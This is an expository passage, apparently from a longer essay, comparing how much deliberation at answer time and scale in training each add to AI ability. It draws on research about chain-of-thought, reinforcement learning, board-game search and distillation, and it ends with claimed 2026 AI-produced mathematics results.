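The model's parameters were the same in every row, so the gain of about 52 points came from how the system used the model and checked its work. The basic pipeline lost 5.75 points when Moghe and Chin removed the program-writing copy's space to think, but only 0.75 points when they removed the feedback on failed programs. They found that the main limit was a shortage of good ideas, because the software already picked out about 95% of the solutions among the candidates. The puzzles are public, so some may have been in DeepSeek's training data, but this would affect all four methods.

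### Where deliberation adds little

ARC puzzles and competition mathematics suit deliberation unusually well, because each has a definite answer and a solution that divides into steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers and also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, where average gains in the earlier papers were about 7 to 14 points. On other tasks the average gain was less than one point.

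They found the same division within a single exam, MMLU, which covers subjects from law to physics. As much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. They also found that much of the benefit came from carrying out calculations, which ordinary software did better than a model writing out each step.

The models in that study mostly answered directly unless someone asked them to reason. Reasoning models do it anyway, so asking them to think step by step achieves less. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), asking each GPQA Diamond question 25 times. The instruction raised the average scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 points and lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 3. Responses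 also took 20% to 80% longer. This shows only that the prompt adds little to a model that already reasons, though people sometimes mistake it for evidence that reasoning has stopped being useful.

Long reasoning also fails when a model starts from a wrong idea and doesn't give it up. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' written reasoning with their moves and found that they often saw correctly what one action did but failed to work out the general rule. They also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew from training, and sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked. Newer models have since scored higher.

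### Questions about space

Visual questions are a harder test for deliberation in words, because the model may lose information when it describes what it sees. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. A typical question asks which of several objects is closest to the stove, or how large a room is.

"Thinking in Space" attributed about 71% of the mistakes made by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to faulty spatial reasoning, rather than to misrecognising objects or misunderstanding the question. Yet none of the three kinds of deliberation it tested improved the model's average score. Chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought each lowered the score by about 4 points, and taking a vote among several chains lowered it by about 1.

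A different intermediate step, marking the objects' positions on a grid like a simple floor plan, did raise the model's accuracy on questions about relative distance by 10 points. The grid keeps all the positions in a form the model can compare, whereas a sentence such as "the chair is near the table" leaves out most of that information.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also had no special training in this kind of reasoning. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that chain-of-thought prompts didn't help smaller Qwen2-VL models with VSI-Bench either. Reinforcement learning then raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score by about 12 points. But they trained it on spatial questions like those in the test, so the gain may come more from practice than from longer reasoning.

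The best evidence on 2026 models, unlike the original finding, shows that deliberation can now help with some spatial questions, though it comes from a different test. In the Flip Test described earlier, Gemini 4 Argon did better when it wrote and ran code to measure the picture than when it answered directly. But the code supplied exact measurements, which is different from reasoning at greater length in words. The Flip Test also uses single pictures, so it doesn't show whether current models can reason through a video of an unfamiliar house.

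### Does reinforcement learning create ability or draw it out?

The theorems about transformers show that deliberation can let a network solve problems it can't solve in a single pass. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything further. It might teach a model to solve problems the base model could never solve, or it might only make the model more likely to use reasoning it had already learned in pretraining.

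Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they sample a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. If 10 of 200 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

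Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

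Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and that after reinforcement learning it has a 90% chance of solving each of 70 of them but never solves the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

Training has made the model far more reliable, but it has also narrowed the range of problems it can solve at all. This can happen because reinforcement learning makes successful approaches more likely and others less likely, including rare ones that would have worked on different problems.

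Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave the trained models' solutions a reasonably high probability, so they could usually have produced those solutions themselves. By contrast, training on chains written by a stronger model extended the range of problems that a model could solve, apparently because it introduced new ways of reasoning.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' chains on hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, and in programming a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its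 reasoning was also sound. By that measure, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their lead on AIME problems even with many attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how well that model can spot a bad argument.

A second reply is that earlier researchers stopped training too soon. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They periodically reset the reference model that keeps training from changing the parameters too far. Single-attempt scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 on logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt.

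This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities, but it has two weaknesses. First, the starting model had already learned from reasoning chains written by DeepSeek R1, so it wasn't a base model. Second, a model that fails on all of several hundred attempts might still succeed on one in a million, and no practical experiment could rule that out. The Nvidia team also found that gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong. Mathematics, where Yue and colleagues did much of their work, may therefore be a poor place to look for new abilities.

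Moghe and Chin's 2026 experiment supports the view that much of a model's ability is hidden until something draws it out. Their pipeline more than quadrupled DeepSeek V3.2's score without new training. But DeepSeek had already trained that model with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the hidden ability came from pretraining.

Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only draws out those that pretraining supplied matters less in practice than the argument suggests, because either way it can make a model reliable enough to complete long projects. A base model that finds the right answer once in 50 attempts is useful only if something can pick that answer out. Differences in reliability also compound over a project. If a project has 20 stages and the model gets one attempt at each, a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each stage completes the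 whole project 12% of the time, while one that succeeds 2% of the time practically never does.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known attack on reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which argued that mathematics tests measure reasoning poorly because models may have seen similar problems in training. It instead tested models on four puzzles that can be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

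"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without thinking on a set of puzzles. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better and used far fewer tokens. Thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both versions failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the thinking models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

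Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed a Claude model as co-author. He pointed out a clear mistake in the Apple study, which had counted models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution because the boat was too small. He also argued that the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more moves than the models had room to write, and that models did well when he asked for a short program that would print the moves.

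The objection about length is only partly right. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 10 tokens per move and 99.9% accuracy on each move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
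| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

Fifteen discs are far beyond the limit, but the models were already failing at around ten, where the solution would have fitted easily. A very small error rate is enough to cause such a collapse, so the collapse doesn't show that the models didn't understand the puzzle. Someone who knows the method perfectly might also make a mistake in a thousand moves. But people would normally check their work or use a computer, and the models in Apple's tests had no tools.

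Checking every move is enough to remove the collapse. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a small non-reasoning OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the method and asked for one move per call, sampling answers for each move until one led the others by a set number of votes. This shows that deliberation can be made reliable over very long sequences when the method is known, but not that a model can find the method itself.

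ARC-AGI-3 requires players to find both the rules and the method. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and watched it play a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

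## Can scale and deliberation replace each other?

When deliberation improves a model's score, more training might have improved it just as much. Board games are the best place to test this because a program's strength is easy to measure and researchers can vary how much it trains independently of how far it searches before each move.

### An exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a network learns by playing against itself. During play, the network guides a search through possible continuations, and Jones varied the size of this search from 1 position to 512.

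He compared the players using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about 76% of games. In Hex, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points until the networks approached perfect play. On a 9 by 9 board, it also let a network play equally well with about 15 times less search. As log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, players of equal strength satisfy

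(training compute)^1.18 × (search compute) ≈ constant

By this rule, 100 times as much training replaces 225 times as much search. The exchange stops when the search is down to one position, because the program has to run the network at least once to choose a move.

A training run takes far more compute than one move, so extra training saves compute overall only after many moves, even though the rate seems to favour training. Suppose training takes 1 million units of compute and each move takes 15. Training ten times as much takes another 9 million units and saves 14 per move, so it reduces the total only after about 640,000 moves. Jones was surprised that search, which uses so much less compute, could substitute for training so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might come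 up.

Hex on a small board is a favourable case because the best networks reached perfect play, which neither kind of compute could improve on. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Training in Jones's experiment also included a 64-position search before every practice move, so the results don't show how much training helps without search.

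### Go and chess with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go without human games, shows how much search can add to a strong network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered two versions of the program in a tournament. Both used the same network, but one searched for five seconds per move and the other played whichever move the network rated most likely. The version without search was rated close to the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. The version with search was rated 2,130 Elo points higher, a gap at which the weaker version would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 between them.

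*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives similar estimates for KataGo, a later Go program. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. It becomes superhuman at around 128 playouts (simulated continuations) per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured a chess program that runs on a single consumer graphics card. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested two well-known chess programs.

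| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Amount of search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| KataGo (Go) | about 2,738 | about 4,500 | 512 playouts |
| Self-play program of 2026 (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |

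The ratings come from different tournaments, so they are useful mainly for comparing gains within a row. Those gains also depend on the amount of search. For AlphaZero and Leela, the table uses the better of two ways to play without search.

For KataGo, each doubling of search adds roughly the same number of points, and a better network starts from a higher rating and gains about as much, so a developer can trade search for training or the reverse. The 2026 chess program had diminishing returns, and its last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. If Go followed the rate Jones found for Hex, 500 points for every tenfold increase in training, AlphaGo Zero would have needed about 18,000 times as much training to play as well without search. There is no particular reason to expect the Hex rate to apply to Go, but the figure gives a sense of how much more training it might take to replace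 search.

### Search moved into training

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess player that doesn't search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move, producing 15.3 billion scored moves. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. During a game, the transformer scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without working out what might follow.

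The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. In a tournament among programs it scored 2,299, compared with 2,025 for a version with 9 million parameters. Stockfish scored 2,711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move. The researchers don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

But this doesn't show that scale can do without search, because the network learned from the results of searches. Producing its training data would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Ruoss and colleagues had moved the search into training, so it was done once instead of in every game. They also kept a little search during play. When the network rated its top five moves as almost certain wins, Stockfish checked the position and could choose among those moves, because the network sometimes switched between ways of winning without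 finishing the game.

The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) has a slightly higher rating than the DeepMind network and uses a thirtieth of the computation per move. It encodes how squares relate to one another on a chessboard and chooses a move in a single pass. Better design can therefore replace a good deal of scale, at least in chess. But the network's training data also came from search. The data consisted of 500 million games in which an older program had examined 600 positions before each move, or roughly 60 trillion positions at about 200 moves a game.

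A trained network can also detect things that a search misses. In one game, Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as easily winning. Its opponent had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network identified the position as a probable draw in a single pass. Search lets a program look further ahead, but examining billions of positions doesn't help if the program evaluates them all wrongly.

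Search during training may not be strictly necessary. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go network without search for five months on seven graphics cards, and report that it played about as well as AlphaGo. The network learned from the outcomes of games against itself, so the result is evidence for learning by trial and error, not for learning from recordings. Matching AlphaGo is also a much lower standard than matching AlphaGo Zero with search.

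### When does a small language model beat a large one?

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same exchange works for language models. They gave a small model extra computation on competition mathematics, either to revise its answers or to search among possible steps with a trained verifier. They compared it with a model about 14 times larger that wrote one solution to each problem, and kept the total computation for training and answering the same for both.

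A short calculation shows how many tokens the small model can afford. If a model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and writes A tokens over its working life, its total cost is about 6ND + 2NA. A model M times larger that trains on the same data costs M times as much. If the developer spends the difference on longer answers from the small model, it can write

k = M + 3(M − 1) × D/A

times as many tokens per question as the large one. For a model 14 times larger:

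| Tokens written over the model's life | Extra tokens the small model can write per question |
|---|---|
| One tenth of its training tokens | 404 times as many |
| The same as its training tokens | 53 times as many |
| Ten times its training tokens | 18 times as many |

A developer who expects few questions can therefore have the small model use a lot of computation on each, while a popular chatbot can use much less per question. Snell and colleagues found that the small model could outperform the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra computation at answer time helped little, and the larger model was a better use of computation. The larger model also compared more favorably as the expected number of questions rose.

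*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that search made up for a much larger difference in size. With search, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best search method depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the process reward model, a second network that scores each step. That network adds its own knowledge, so the result doesn't show what 1 billion parameters can do alone. The large model also wrote out its reasoning, so the experiment compared two amounts of deliberation rather than deliberation with a single pass.

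*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a theoretical explanation for some of this. It treats reasoning as a partly random walk among skills that a model has learned in training. Its equations reproduce the common findings that accuracy tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute and that the best strategy changes with the task's difficulty and the model's ability. On this account, training supplies the skills and deliberation combines them. That makes the two partly interchangeable, since a model with more reliable skills needs fewer attempts to combine them correctly.

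### Training a model that will get many attempts

Snell and colleagues started from models that already existed. A developer who knows in advance that a model will get many attempts at each question can plan its training accordingly. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how. They choose the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together, subject to two budgets:

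6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ inference budget per token of the answer

A smaller model can train on more data for the same cost, and it also gets more attempts. One of their two methods adds a term for attempts to the usual scaling law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The last term shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The other method predicts the share of questions for which at least one attempt is correct, and it has to allow for some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, an average of 25%. If every question had a 25% chance, ten attempts at each would solve about 94% of them. The model would actually solve about 50%, because repeated attempts can't help with questions it never gets right.

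Both methods recommend "overtraining", which means training a small model on far more data than the compute-optimal amount for its size, usually put at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, Roberts and colleagues trained 21 such models and compared them with conventionally trained ones at equal compute. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had only 37 million parameters and a training budget of about 3,100 tokens per parameter. It got 27 attempts per question and scored 49.9%. The best conventional model had 455 million parameters, got two attempts and scored 27.3%. The overtrained models did better on all eight tests and stayed ahead after further training, though some of the scores were below 2%.

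In these results, deliberation shifts the best use of a training budget away from parameters and towards data, so training data is no less important. That would suit someone with a huge supply of video if the finding also holds for sensory data, which Roberts and colleagues didn't test. All their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, so a real system would need a verifier to get the same benefit.

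### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest chat model so far. It had no reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. OpenAI had released o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, a month earlier. The company's published scores allow a rough comparison between the two approaches, with GPT-4o, an older chat model, as a baseline:

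| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5, the larger model, beat GPT-4o on all four tests, so it isn't proof that scaling had stopped working, though it is often described that way. o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics but far worse at recalling facts, because a small model can't work out an obscure date of birth by thinking for longer.

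The comparison has several confounds. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, although GPT-4.5 cost about 34 times as much per output token, which suggests that it was much larger. OpenAI trained o3-mini specifically on mathematics, science and programming, so some of its lead may come from that training. GPT-4.5 could also write out steps before answering, so its results don't show what a model can do in a single pass. DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment is cleaner because it started and finished with the same network, but it shows only what reasoning training adds, not what more scale would have added instead.

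The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Quantifying the Algorithmic Improvement from Reasoning Models* (2025) that reasoning training was worth roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on some mathematics and science tests. The estimate is rough because the models compared also differ in other ways. On the factual questions in the table, the reasoning model did worse than an ordinary chat model, which suggests that no single multiplier could apply to every task.

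### What can a single pass do now?

Models have also improved at answering in a single pass. In *Measuring No CoT Math Time Horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models mathematics problems and made them answer immediately, without writing out any steps. He measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a typical AIME contestant would take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model he tested, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and time horizons had been doubling roughly every nine months.

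At that rate, the horizon would reach about eight minutes by late 2026. AIME contestants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes per problem, so if the trend continues, models might be able to answer typical AIME problems in a single pass about a year and a half after Opus 4.5. Greenblatt used Opus 4.5 to estimate how long people would take and did not time any contestants.

In a separate experiment, he found that recent models did better if the prompt repeated the problem or added meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, before the answer. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on one set of problems from about 45% to 51%. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had found that a row of dots made no difference. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, which newer models have apparently learned to use, but it doesn't add layers.

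Greenblatt then tested whether models could combine facts without writing anything down. For example, to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model must recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of two-step questions correctly, but only about a third of three-step ones. Models are clearly getting more capable in a single pass, but each additional step still lowers accuracy a lot.

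### Learning to skip the steps

Distillation can improve a single pass by training one model to reproduce the results of another that uses more computation. The DeepMind chess network is an example. AlphaGo Zero is also an example in a sense, because its network repeatedly learns to choose the moves that its own search selected. Distillation usually loses some performance. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a much smaller distilled network scored 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, 378 points below the full-sized one.

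Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) did something similar with language in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They trained a model to write out the steps of a multiplication, then removed the steps a few at a time while training continued, until it had to give the answer directly. With this method, GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, learned to multiply 9-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training without the steps failed beyond 4 digits.

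This is an impressive case of training replacing deliberation, but multiplication is unusually well suited to it. A person multiplies one digit at a time, but most of the work can be done in parallel, and multiplication belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that a shallow network can solve in principle. The network may have learned a parallel method rather than a faster version of the written steps, and other problems may not have such a method.

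A model can also reason without putting its reasoning into words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues fed a network's last internal vector back in as its next input instead of converting it into a word. On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 16.5% without reasoning steps, 34.1% with this method and 42.9% with ordinary chain-of-thought. On a logic test that required planning, the method scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for chain-of-thought. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, which may help the model avoid committing to one too early.

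Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run the same group of layers many times before it produces each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, they report that its scores on reasoning tests improved with more repetitions, up to an amount of computation equal to that of a 50-billion-parameter model.

Both of these designs still use deliberation. They spend extra computation on each question and pass the results from one round to the next, just as a chain of thought does. The only difference is that they don't write the steps out, which makes the reasoning much harder for people to inspect. Such a network would let a defender of sensory training avoid language at answer time, but it wouldn't show that a single pass is enough.

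### Where the exchange breaks down

Deliberation replaces scale most easily on problems of moderate difficulty. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, ten attempts will include a correct one 89% of the time. If its chance is one in a million, all ten will almost certainly fail, and doubling the model's size may help far more than doubling the number of attempts. Deliberation can still solve hard problems if they divide into steps that the model can manage, as search in Hex and Go shows.

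The benefit of extra attempts also depends on how accurately they are judged. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) uses a simple statistical model in which a system makes k guesses at a number and a judge chooses among them. With a perfect judge, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/k², because the nearest of k guesses spread around the target is typically about 1/k away. With a sufficiently bad judge, the error falls at first and then rises, because more guesses make it more likely that one will land near the wrong answer the judge favors.

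Halder and Pehlevan found a similar best number of attempts when real language models answered school mathematics questions and another model judged the answers. They also showed that, in their statistical model, the advantage of using compute for inference instead of training shrinks as the task gets harder. Agarwal and colleagues found that results kept improving with more compute when they chose the best strategy for each model, so the decline isn't inevitable. But someone working on an open research problem may not know which strategy is best or which judge to trust.

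Programs can be confidently wrong even where search normally works well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a specially trained opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though KataGo was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. The opponent had found positions that KataGo's network misjudged, and a search that relies on those judgements can repeat the mistake.

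Missing knowledge also limits deliberation. A model can't work out a fact it hasn't learned unless that fact follows from others it has learned. If it has tools, it can look the fact up, but then it is relying on new information as well as deliberation. Similarly, in Assran and colleagues' robot tests, search didn't make up for a world model that predicted physical outcomes poorly.

Scale can't easily replace deliberation on problems that need many steps in sequence, because wider layers and more data don't increase the number of serial steps in a single pass. Distillation can avoid this limit when a problem has a parallel shortcut, as multiplication does, or when an approximate answer is good enough, as in most chess positions.

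## Where would ability beyond the human level come from?

People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from, and much of the video shows what people do. The argument from prediction may be correct that training can reward abilities beyond the human level, but predicting what a person will do is a different task from finding the best thing to do. For example, a network that perfectly predicts the moves of average chess players will play like an average chess player, mistakes included.

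### How a model can outperform its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that plain imitation can't beat the best teacher if each example is equally likely to come from any of the teachers. A perfect imitator's answers are then an average of the teachers' answers, so its expected score is the average of theirs.

The imitator can do better than the people it imitates if it always gives its most probable answer instead of sampling. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different blunder. A perfect imitator gives the best move a probability of 60% and each blunder about 13%. It does no better than the players if it samples, but it is right every time if it always plays the most probable move, because this is in effect a majority vote.

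Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers that learned chess from records of online games, each limited to players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500 when they chose their most probable moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to better players' moves varying less, which leaves fewer individual errors for a vote to cancel. They say the effect removes errors and is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

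In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on invented facts from simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made different mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They describe two other ways a model can outperform every source it learns from. It can rely on lawyers for law and cryptographers for codes. It can also combine what different people know, such as when one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born.

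Combining many people's knowledge could take a model a long way, since nobody has read everything. But taking a majority vote among their answers fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have thought about physics in Newton's terms. Taking the majority view of physicists who all thought that way would not have produced quantum mechanics.

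Recordings of nature avoid part of this problem, since they contain no human mistakes to copy. But footage of surgeons shows only operations that surgeons have performed, so a better operation that nobody has tried isn't in the data.

### How AlphaZero improves on its own play

AlphaZero surpassed people at chess and Go without any human games to imitate. Its network and its search improve each other in a loop:

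1. For the current position, the network gives each legal move a probability, P(a), and estimates who will win, v.
2. The program explores several hundred continuations. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average estimate for positions reached through that move, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant.
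3. The program turns the number of tries for each move into a new set of probabilities, π(a), and uses these to choose its move.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a), plus a small penalty on large parameters.
6. The improved network plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

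The formula in step 2 makes the search start with moves that the network rates highly but gradually try others. Say the network gives move A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, and the search finds that A loses a piece six moves later. After 800 tries, the search might have tried A 160 times, B 600 times and C 40 times. Training then pushes the network towards those proportions (20%, 75% and 5%), so next time it will favour B before searching. The next search starts from better first choices and can find subtler mistakes.

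The loop depends on the rules of the game, which supply the legal moves and the results. Without results, a network could rate every position as exactly even, and its ratings would match those from its own search, so training would have nothing to correct. Like the collapsed JEPA model described earlier, the network would have zero error without having learned anything.

Learning from game results also corrects only the mistakes that come up in practice games. KataGo learned in much the same way, yet a specially trained opponent found positions it misjudged.

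### Proof checkers and tests in place of rules

Proof checkers and software tests serve the same purpose for reasoning models as the rules do in chess. They identify a model's successful attempts, so it can learn from answers that are better than its typical one.

In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the player, so the difficulty rises automatically as the player improves. Mathematical problems don't adjust in this way, and a model learns nothing from problems it always fails.

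AlphaProof partly solved this by making its own practice material. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes a further method, inventing variations of a difficult problem and learning to solve those first. In 2024 AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several language models reached gold-medal standard a year later.

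### What AI systems proved in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so solving them doesn't show whether a system has gone beyond what mathematicians know. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI expanded its tests on research problems after its models' scores on existing mathematics benchmarks levelled off near the top.

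In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) added ten more results in August.

On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. An unreleased model had produced them from about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The model may have solved others, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

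The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens. This is about 70 to 1,300 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol wrote per task on the broad index mentioned earlier.

One of the most important results is also among the best checked. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial ones have real part 1/2. The model produced a 199-page proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The proof has a complete version in Lean, the proof-checking software, and someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for it to differ from the intended claim.

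Other claims are less certain:

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | What outsiders have been able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem (fluid flow) | 8 September | The Lean proof runs, but doesn't match the written paper |
| Riemann zeta function | 6 October | Complete Lean proof, replicated |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | 6 October | Depends on two other new results that were unconfirmed on 10 October |
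| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | 26 October | The model's output is public and experts are studying it |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | The model's output is public and experts are studying it |
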